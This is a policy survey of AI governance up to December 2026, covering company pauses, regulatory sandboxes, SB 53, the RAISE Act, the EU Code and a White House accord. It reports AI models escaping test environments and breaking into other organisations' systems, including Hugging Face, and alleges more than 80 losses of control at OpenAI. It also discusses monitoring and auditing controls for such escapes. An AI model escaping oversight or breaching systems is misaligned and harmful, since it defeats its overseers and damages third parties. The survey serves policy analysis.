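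METR's work shows the value and the limits of an outside check. METR revealed that Anthropic's public wording had understated the acceleration, which readers of the public report could not have discovered. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's publications. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the public has to trust METR's judgement without seeing the basis for it.

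### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic took a more expensive step on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

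Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

No published commitment appears to have obliged Anthropic to do any of this. It had dropped its pause commitment nine months earlier, and version 3.1 says only that the company remains free to pause. The policy may still have influenced the decision. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had declared that its research threshold was met. The roadmap goals that followed from this include better security and alignment, the two purposes of the delay.

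Amodei (2026) gives a different context for the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a federal law on frontier AI and presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following it voluntarily. Amodei also argues that responsible practices attract recruits, who then tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Either motive could lead a company to delay a model, with or without a safety framework.

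It is hard to estimate how much Anthropic stands to lose. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits the theory that a company can gain from standing out as careful.

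The six-week delay probably has little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, in which the delay pushes back their arrival by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can begin the postponed run with better methods and recover much of the lost time.

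This estimate does not measure the benefit Anthropic said it wanted from the delay. The extra six weeks will have been useful if they stop a thief from copying the model, even if the model arrives only days later. To judge that benefit, an outsider would need to compare Anthropic's security in November with its security when training begins.

The 14-day wait could slow development more if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland predicts that applying it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

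In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposes for illustration that Anthropic is six model generations away from a decisive level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

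## 2020 to December 2026: regulatory sandboxes for AI

In a regulatory sandbox, officials and the company agree on the conditions of a test, and the officials can stop it. By contrast, when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training in 2026, each company set its own conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them.

AI sandboxes come in two kinds. In a compliance sandbox, the law stays in force and officials help a company work out how to obey it. Norway, Britain and the European Union have mostly chosen this approach. In a waiver sandbox, which Utah and Texas offer, officials suspend some legal requirements during the test. A compliance sandbox can improve a product if the company would otherwise have misunderstood or neglected the law. A waiver sandbox removes a legal protection, so the test's conditions have to protect the public at least as well, unless that protection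 was unnecessary.

### A sandbox test under the EU AI Act

Article 57 of the AI Act sets out the EU's procedure for regulatory sandboxes. The Act classes some systems as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such software, a start-up has to complete a conformity assessment to show that the software meets requirements such as those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The sandbox helps the start-up prepare for that assessment.

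The start-up first applies to its national authority. In November 2026 the European Commission adopted common rules for all these sandboxes. Their preamble appears in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487 av 10. november 2026* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law. Officials judge each application on how unclear the law is for the product, what they would learn from the test, how the public would benefit and how innovative the system is. Start-ups and other small companies get priority and normally pay nothing, while larger companies may have to cover the cost. Rejected applicants can appeal, which Britain's financial sandbox does not allow.

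The start-up and the authority then agree on a plan that sets out the objectives, the safeguards and the help that officials will give. For the hiring software, the plan might limit the trial to 500 applicants and require a recruiter to review every rejection.

Officials look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during the test, which can be a simulation or involve real applicants. The data-protection authority takes part if the test uses personal data. If, for example, the software rejected qualified women more often than equally qualified men, the start-up would have to fix the problem adequately. If it could not, officials could end the test and would then have to inform the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models.

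After the test, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did and what they learned from it. The start-up can show the report to the bodies that assess its software, which must take it "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. But under the Commission's rules, completing a sandbox test is not official approval to sell the product.

The main legal benefit is protection from fines. Authorities cannot fine a participant for breaking the AI Act if it kept to its plan and followed their guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws, such as data-protection law, if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance. It does not cover harm to other people, so an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected might still be able to sue the start-up for damages.

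Legal scholars and engineers disagree about whether the Act fully applies to sandbox participants. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues write in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that authorities may temporarily excuse participants from some duties, such as keeping certain records. Ahern thinks the Act still applies during the test, because the protection from fines removes the penalty for a breach without making the breach lawful. Article 57 supports Ahern's reading, since it requires officials to use whatever discretion they have to support innovation but does not give them a general power to waive the Act.

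Buscemi, Simonetto and their co-authors also divide the process into 29 activities and distinguish two ways of taking part. A company can ask only for legal guidance, or it can also have experts test its system for accuracy, bias, robustness and security. The Act does not make this distinction, but the choice affects how much a company's participation should reassure the public, because a company that chose only legal guidance could leave the sandbox without any official or outside expert having tested its software.

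### The new deadline and the common principles

The Act originally required each member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* states that the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

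The sandboxes and the high-risk rules were originally due on the same day, which would have left many companies no time to test their products before they had to comply. Most of these companies will now have four months if their sandbox opens on the last permitted day, and officials will need some of that time to choose participants. A test in Britain's financial sandbox usually lasts six months. Companies that enter earlier will have more time, but protection from fines will be less useful to them because authorities cannot fine anyone under high-risk rules that do not yet apply.

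Many countries needed the extra year. The European Parliamentary Research Service, citing Ahern, reports that only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025. Five other countries were setting one up, and four had said they would.

On 4 December 2026 the member states also agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported that the principles cover who can take part, who is liable for harm, how authorities protect confidential information and when they should stop an experiment. They allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements and call for guidance on collecting and analysing results, which earlier sandboxes often did badly.

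The December agreement is a recommendation, so governments do not have to follow it. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) nevertheless sees the Commission's September proposal for it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The proposal applied to areas that EU legislation did not yet cover, according to an extract published by Europalov. The AI Act has its own sandbox rules, so the agreement probably does not let authorities exempt a company from the Act.

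### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

Ahern identifies three problems that could limit what the EU's sandboxes achieve. One is that authorities may lack the capacity to run them. An authority that supervises a test of hiring software needs staff who understand machine learning, product safety, data protection and discrimination law. Few authorities have all this expertise, and other bodies enforce some of the laws involved. Financial sandboxes needed a lot of staff time even though their officials mostly worked with rules they knew well. If officials do not understand a system, they may miss a danger, and companies will stop trusting their advice.

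Coordination is difficult because each country runs its own sandbox. Two authorities may interpret the same requirement differently, which would let companies apply to the more lenient one. Ahern wrote before the Commission adopted its common rules, which provide for uniform selection criteria, shared templates and recognition of results across the EU. The rules should make the procedures more alike, but officials will still have to judge the results. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out in *MARLA* (2026) that experts have not agreed what level of bias, accuracy or robustness complies with the Act in a given setting.

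If one authority accepts a gap of five percentage points between the software's rejection rates for equally qualified men and women, and another accepts only two, a company with a gap of four points would have reason to apply to the first. EU-wide recognition of its exit reports could make the lenient authority even more attractive.

The third problem is that companies may not want to take part. Sandboxes give them little relief from the law and no presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a product complies. A company that follows harmonised standards, the technical standards recognised under EU law, gets that presumption and can often assess its own product. Those standards were late when Ahern wrote, but once ready they will give companies an alternative to the sandboxes, as will the EU's free advice desk and private testing firms.

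Entering a sandbox also has drawbacks. A company may have to show its algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with its competitors. Spain tried to reassure applicants by promising permanent confidentiality. The officials may also find faults that the company would rather not disclose. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large firms with good legal advice may feel they can do without a sandbox, whereas small firms often cannot afford the alternatives.

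These burdens are likely to produce a selection effect, because a company that suspects its software discriminates has more to fear from an inspection than one that has already checked. If careful companies are more likely to apply, officials will learn little about products on the wider market from good results in the sandbox.

Some scholars propose making sandboxes more attractive by giving companies a presumption of conformity when they leave. Companies would then avoid repeating the same tests, but the danger of riskwashing would increase. As a compromise, Luxembourg's sandbox is due to give companies an assurance about compliance, while independent assessors still decide whether to certify the product. Ahern also suggests that sandboxes could require participants to carry insurance for harm to third parties. This would protect the public and limit a company's losses, though a start-up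 would have to pay the premium.

### Results in Norway, Britain and Spain

Several compliance sandboxes have completed tests. Most have chosen a small number of projects from a larger group of applicants.

| Scheme | Projects chosen | Examples of what they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's data-protection sandbox, first round, 2021 | 4 of 25 applications | Predicting the length of sick leave; profiling employees for security training |
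| Britain's data-protection sandbox, first round, 2019 | 10 of 64 applications | Bias in software that compares faces with identity documents |
| Spain's AI pilot, 2025 | 12 of 44 applications | Credit scoring, facial recognition, checking job applications, transcribing emergency calls |
| Britain's AI Airlock, pilot, from 2024 | 5 | Drafting parts of radiology reports; monitoring medical AI in hospitals |
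| Britain's AI Airlock, second phase, from 2025 | 7 | Taking clinical notes; diagnosing cancer and eye disease |

One of the clearest changes to a product came from a project in Norway's sandbox. Secure Practice, a security company, wanted to profile employees to give each of them suitable training against online scams. An employer with access to the profiles could have used them to single out careless staff. During the project, the company and the data-protection authority agreed on a design that would show employers results only for groups. The company adopted this safeguard at the design stage, but the sandbox's effect is less certain. A company that asks a privacy regulator for help is already concerned about privacy and might have chosen a similar design anyway.

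In another Norwegian project, the welfare agency NAV wanted to predict how long people would be on sick leave, so that it could avoid calling them to unnecessary meetings. The project concluded that NAV could use such predictions to support its decisions, but that it was uncertain whether the law allowed NAV to train the model on people's records. NAV needed a clearer legal basis, which had to come from legislators.

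In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, opened its sandbox to any innovative use of personal data, including AI. The identity company Yoti joined a later round with a system that estimates a person's age from a photograph. It used the sandbox to work on extending the system to children aged 6 to 12, including how to handle their photographs lawfully. The system then covered this age group, which might help websites keep young children away from unsuitable material, but measuring that benefit would require data from the websites that adopted it.

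The main documented result of Spain's pilot is a set of guidelines on complying with the AI Act, which the country's AI agency drew on the pilot to write and published in December 2025. Ahern reports that officials chose products from different sectors to learn as much as possible, and that they planned from the start to publish what they learned. Firms outside the pilot can use the guidelines too, which partly answers the objection that sandboxes help very few companies for the money they cost. But the pilot could not show whether its participants would do better in a real conformity assessment, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

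Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. Its pilot dealt with three problems: explaining an AI system's predictions to doctors, preventing language models from generating fabricated medical information, and noticing when a product's performance declines after a hospital adopts it. The company Automedica tested a system that bases its answers on approved clinical guidelines, and Newton's Tree tested a service that monitors other AI products. Much of the work used simulations, which protect patients but cannot show how busy doctors will react to a wrong answer.

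For the second phase, the regulator chose seven more products and planned to continue testing into 2026. It intended the Airlock's findings to inform a national commission drafting new rules for AI in healthcare. To show that the Airlock caused a particular change, the commission would have to identify which test persuaded it.

None of these schemes compared its participants with similar companies that stayed outside. The published results are mostly case studies, which can show that a design changed but not how often it would have changed anyway. *MARLA*, by Buscemi and colleagues, cites a 2025 review by Hilary Allen, the critic of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that participants' gains lead to better regulation. *MARLA* recommends that authorities define their objectives in advance, keep negative results and report evidence in a comparable form.

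The AI Act meets these recommendations only in part. National authorities must publish yearly reports, or summaries of them, on results, incidents and lessons. But an authority can publish an individual exit report only if the company agrees. Companies with good results are more likely to agree, so the published exit reports may make sandboxes look more successful than they are.

### Waivers in Utah and Texas

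A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, separate from the office that runs the state's sandbox for legal services. The AI office can sign regulatory mitigation agreements that reduce or suspend specified legal requirements or penalties for a company while it tests a product under agreed conditions.

In January 2026 Utah announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. Normally a doctor or another licensed professional has to approve each renewal. Under the agreement, the system can approve some of them by itself. Patients answer its questions about their health and medicines, and it then renews the prescription or refers them to a doctor. The main safety conditions were:

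- The system can renew about 190 common medicines, but not drugs for pain or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, or injections.
- Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works without review.
- The system passes uncertain cases to a doctor.
- The company carries malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions.

Supporters argue that most prescription renewals are routine and that patients who struggle to get one may stop taking a medicine they need. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, warned of serious risks to patients when AI decides on renewals without a doctor's input. A patient might not mention a new symptom that a doctor would have asked about.

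The review of 250 renewals is a meaningful check, but it can detect only fairly common errors. Even if doctors found no dangerous mistakes in 250 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, doctors would need to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a dangerous mistake. The state could also compare hospital visits and missed medicines between Doctronic's patients and similar patients who renew through a doctor. This would show whether easier access outweighed any additional errors.

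Texas has a broader scheme under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can apply to the state's Department of Information Resources to test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licences or other permissions that Texas law normally requires. The company must explain the system's benefits and risks, say how it will deal with harm, and report every quarter on performance and user feedback. During the test, the state cannot punish the company for breaking a waived requirement.

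Texas doesn't allow waivers of the Act's core prohibitions, which include developing AI to encourage suicide or crime, to discriminate unlawfully or to produce child sexual abuse material. But many of these prohibitions depend on the developer's intent, so they offer little protection against a company that causes harm through carelessness. This makes the quarterly reports, which participants write themselves, important.

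### The proposed federal SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, introduced the SANDBOX Act in the US Congress in September 2025. Under the bill, an AI company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that stood in the way of its product. The company would have to describe the possible harm to health, safety and consumers and explain how it would limit that harm. The agency responsible for each regulation would review the request. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

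Cruz and other supporters argue that agencies wrote many regulations long before modern AI and that some of them block useful products without protecting anyone. For instance, a rule might require a human signature on a decision that software makes more accurately. Waivers would let companies show this in practice. The White House would report to Congress on which rules it had waived, so that legislators could change them for everyone. Supporters add that companies would remain liable for harm to consumers and would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

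Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen object that the bill would let companies test risky products on the public. They also object that the White House could overrule an agency that had refused a waiver. For example, a drug regulator might reject a request because of evidence about patients, and political appointees with less expertise might then grant it. An agency that missed its deadline would count as having no objection, which would favour companies whenever the agency was short of staff.

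Ten years is also far longer than most experiments need, and even Texas allows only three. A company that kept a waiver for a decade would in effect operate under different law from its competitors, the kind of privilege critics of financial sandboxes feared. Shorter waivers that ended automatically unless the company published good results would keep most of the benefits supporters describe.

The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first. Even if it passed, it would probably have little effect on severe risks, because few federal regulations limit what frontier developers can train or release, so there is little for the White House to waive.

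### Frontier developers and severe risks

No frontier developer appears to have put its leading model through a regulatory sandbox. Most participants have been start-ups, public bodies and makers of specialised products. In 2024 the Norwegian university NTNU used Norway's data-protection sandbox to examine Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's models. The participant was the university rather than either developer, and it wanted to know whether Copilot would reveal private documents to the wrong staff, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

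In 2023, Singapore launched a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, a joint project to develop better tests for AI models. Participants included Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Despite its name, the sandbox did not put the launch of a leading model under a regulator's supervision.

The EU's Digital Omnibus has since allowed the AI Office to set up its own sandbox, which could admit frontier developers. It would cover AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. ChatGPT would be an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. But smaller companies would have priority, and OpenAI would not have to apply. It would also have little reason to, given the problems Ahern describes in making sandboxes attractive to companies.

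For now, the Commission learns about these companies' safety problems mainly by asking them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. A sandbox could let officials see a company's test results before it released a model, rather than asking questions after something had gone wrong.

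The usual sandbox test is a poor way to find severe risks. It limits harm by letting only a small number of people use the product, which works well for finding problems that affect many users. Suppose one user in ten million would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. A trial with 10,000 users would have only a 0.1% chance of including such a person, but a product with a billion users would have about 100. Officials would need experts to red-team the model rather than rely on watching ordinary customers.

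Timing is another obstacle. Ahern cites advice from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that sandboxes are most useful for products that are nearly ready for the market. A sandbox for such products would not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States already do some of the specialised testing that severe risks require. They have experts in weapons and hacking, and some developers voluntarily give them early access to models, but the institutes generally cannot stop a release. National authorities under Article 57 can halt a sandbox test but mostly lack that expertise. A sandbox for frontier models would need both the expertise and the power to halt a test, and would have to admit a model while the developer was still training it.

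## 2025 to December 2026: pledges written into law and the White House accord

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to examine frontier models and keep them off the market. The Act is one of three laws that give legal force to documents companies used to write voluntarily. The other two are California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. All three let a developer write much of its own safety framework, so a developer that fears a fine can either keep more of its commitments or make fewer of them.

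### The EU Code of Practice

The Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Signing the Code is optional, but the AI Act requires the duties it covers. Providers of general-purpose models must generally document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they meet these duties, while those that don't sign have to convince regulators that their own methods are adequate.

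Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has to satisfy a regulator, unlike companies that ignored the Seoul pledge.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). OpenAI reportedly earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and 3% of a full year at that rate would be about $800 million.

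On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The office therefore uses the Code as a standard even for companies that rejected it. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

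The AI Office may struggle to check the answers it gets. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The first test of the EU AI Act's enforcement concerns models from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' systems during tests in summer 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, but that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they are put on the market. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved experimental models, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not yet apply to them.

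According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined anyone under the new powers.

### SB 53 and the framework OpenAI wrote for it

California's law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. The Seoul pledge had called for much the same document, but companies faced no penalty for ignoring their own frameworks.

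In September 2026 the Midas Project, which had checked companies against the Seoul pledge, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes the evidence. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to place every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of the three.

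OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most prominent.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, but whether that would be enough depends on what its framework commits it to publish. No court has decided the question. SB 53 has still made the accusation more specific than most complaints about voluntary frameworks. The Midas Project could compare a numbered promise with three named releases, and a public authority could act on the result.

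OpenAI takes in $6.7 billion a quarter, or about $3 million an hour, so the maximum fine for three violations would equal roughly one hour's revenue. Bad publicity and private lawsuits probably deter the company more than the fine does.

The Hugging Face break-in also fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

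### Suing a company over its own assurances

California was able to sue OpenAI without a stronger AI law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, and the front page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which long predate frontier AI.

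Part of the case rests on OpenAI's voluntary statements. The state alleges that the company assured customers and the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. If a court agrees that such statements misled people, a company could be liable for a safety promise that no AI law required it to make.

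The investigation also produced information that OpenAI had not included in its voluntary announcements. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company still refused to describe all the incidents it knew of, and that its replies included "self-serving blog posts" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The state still has to prove these allegations.

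OpenAI also faces a class action over the break-in. If such cases succeed, companies will have more reason to secure their tests, but also to publish fewer specific assurances about them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act will apply similar rules from 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models must register with the state and publish a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. All developers of these models must publish reports on them and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

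The state has exempted the incident reports from its public records law. Secrecy may encourage companies to report candidly, and it keeps details of security weaknesses from attackers. But researchers will not be able to use the reports as they used the Toxics Release Inventory.

The new law may also not cover some incidents. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control or a theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so a similar break-in might not qualify as either.

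New York opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) is the source for the maximum fines and reports that an Illinois law will also start in 2027.

| | EU AI Act and its Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
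|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Signers of the Code's safety chapter give one to the AI Office | Large developers publish one and must follow it | Large developers publish one |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
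| Position in early December 2026 | Information requests; inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | Alleged violations by OpenAI; no known fine | Registration open |

### More cautious documents or safer practice

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond what the law required.

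This arrangement lets a company set an ambitious goal in its voluntary document, miss it and explain why, without being fined. If every published goal became a legal duty, careful lawyers would remove the most ambitious ones. But the public may rely on promises in one document while the state enforces another. Anthropic's pause commitment was in its voluntary policy, so if SB 53 covers only the compliance framework, the company was free to drop that commitment in February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

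A court might not accept the division. California defines a safety framework broadly, as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the definition could also cover the voluntary policies. The state could then enforce the stricter promises in those policies, which would give companies a strong reason to delete them.

Suppose a developer normally runs 20 safety tests on each model but skips two before a rushed launch. It has broken the law if its framework promises all 20, but probably not if the framework promises only "appropriate testing". The developer's conduct is the same in both cases, so a change in a framework's wording is poor evidence of a change in practice.

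There is little evidence that these laws have made companies more cautious about what they promise in writing. In August 2025, xAI weakened its promise to contact law enforcement, but California's governor had not yet signed SB 53. The bill was already under discussion, though, and xAI had just signed part of the EU Code, so legal risk could have played a role.

OpenAI's new framework is evidence of the opposite effect, because regulation seems to have broadened what the company promised to examine. The framework's four categories match the four systemic risks that the EU Code requires signers to assess. They include loss of control, which OpenAI's voluntary framework doesn't assess separately. But OpenAI published no tiers for its next three releases, so outsiders can't tell whether it examined those risks.

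In 2026, OpenAI slowed its training and began to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in, but given the timing, the incident is at least as likely an explanation as the laws. The New York law's revenue threshold might one day allow a better test, because the law requires a developer earning $510 million, but not one earning $490 million, to publish a framework. However, few developers are likely to have revenue close enough to the threshold for the comparison to reveal much.

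### The White House accord

The US federal government chose a pledge instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul pledge, did not sign.

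*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the accord's two-page text. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and ensure that the models don't hack into systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outsider. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that any problems get fixed.

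The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. The table draws on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Stan lists SpaceX where earlier reports of the accord named xAI.

| Layer of the accord | Due by 31 December 2026 | Due by 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place |
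| Internal checks | Form a team to monitor model safety | None |
| External checks | Hire an outside auditor | None |
| Board oversight | None | Aim to hold an independent committee meeting to review compliance |

A company that misses these dates faces no legal penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The accord's text says that governments may eventually need to turn the measures into law, but Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. Companies therefore face little threat of regulation from Washington, although they face some from the states, the EU and the courts.

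### Is the accord precise, targeted and verifiable?

Wang and colleagues recommended, in assessing the 2023 commitments, that pledges be precise, tailored to each company and open to public verification. These criteria are a reasonable test for the White House accord.

The December deadlines make the accord fairly precise about structure, so by New Year's Day anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. The accord is much less precise about safety: the companies will write their own minimum standards, nobody has said what result would count as failing, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have also promised only to "aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company could postpone it without breaking that promise.

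The accord targets a real danger with controls during training and a specific commitment on hacking. Both bear directly on the summer's break-ins that SB 53 failed to cover. But all six companies made the same promises, even though they have different weaknesses and Nvidia mainly makes chips. Under a tailored accord, OpenAI could have promised to limit its leaders' power to override the safety advisory group, and xAI could have promised to set out how a dangerous test result affects a release.

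External auditing makes the accord easier to verify than the 2023 commitments, which let companies assess themselves. How much it helps will depend on what auditors can see. An auditor could test whether a company's monitoring works by staging an escape attempt in its training environment and timing how long the staff take to notice. Reading the monitoring policy would show only that the policy exists. Responsible Care's auditors mostly reviewed written policies, with no detectable effect on pollution.

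Under the four layers, the auditor's findings also go to the company's own board, with no reported requirement to publish them or give them to the government. The public may be able to confirm that six auditors exist without learning what they found. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems.

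Some of the promised work would have happened anyway. METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, and OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. Just before the accord, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test models before release. To measure how much the accord changed, researchers would need to compare what each company had in place on 28 September 2026 with what it has in February 2027. New auditing at a company that had none would be better evidence of an effect than a new contract with an evaluator the company already used.

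### Whether companies have captured AI policy

Companies write the frameworks that California and New York enforce, and they helped shape the accord, so some of these policies look like candidates for regulatory capture. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of SB 53 that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer that follows its own weak rules can be safer from prosecution than one that occasionally breaks strict ones.

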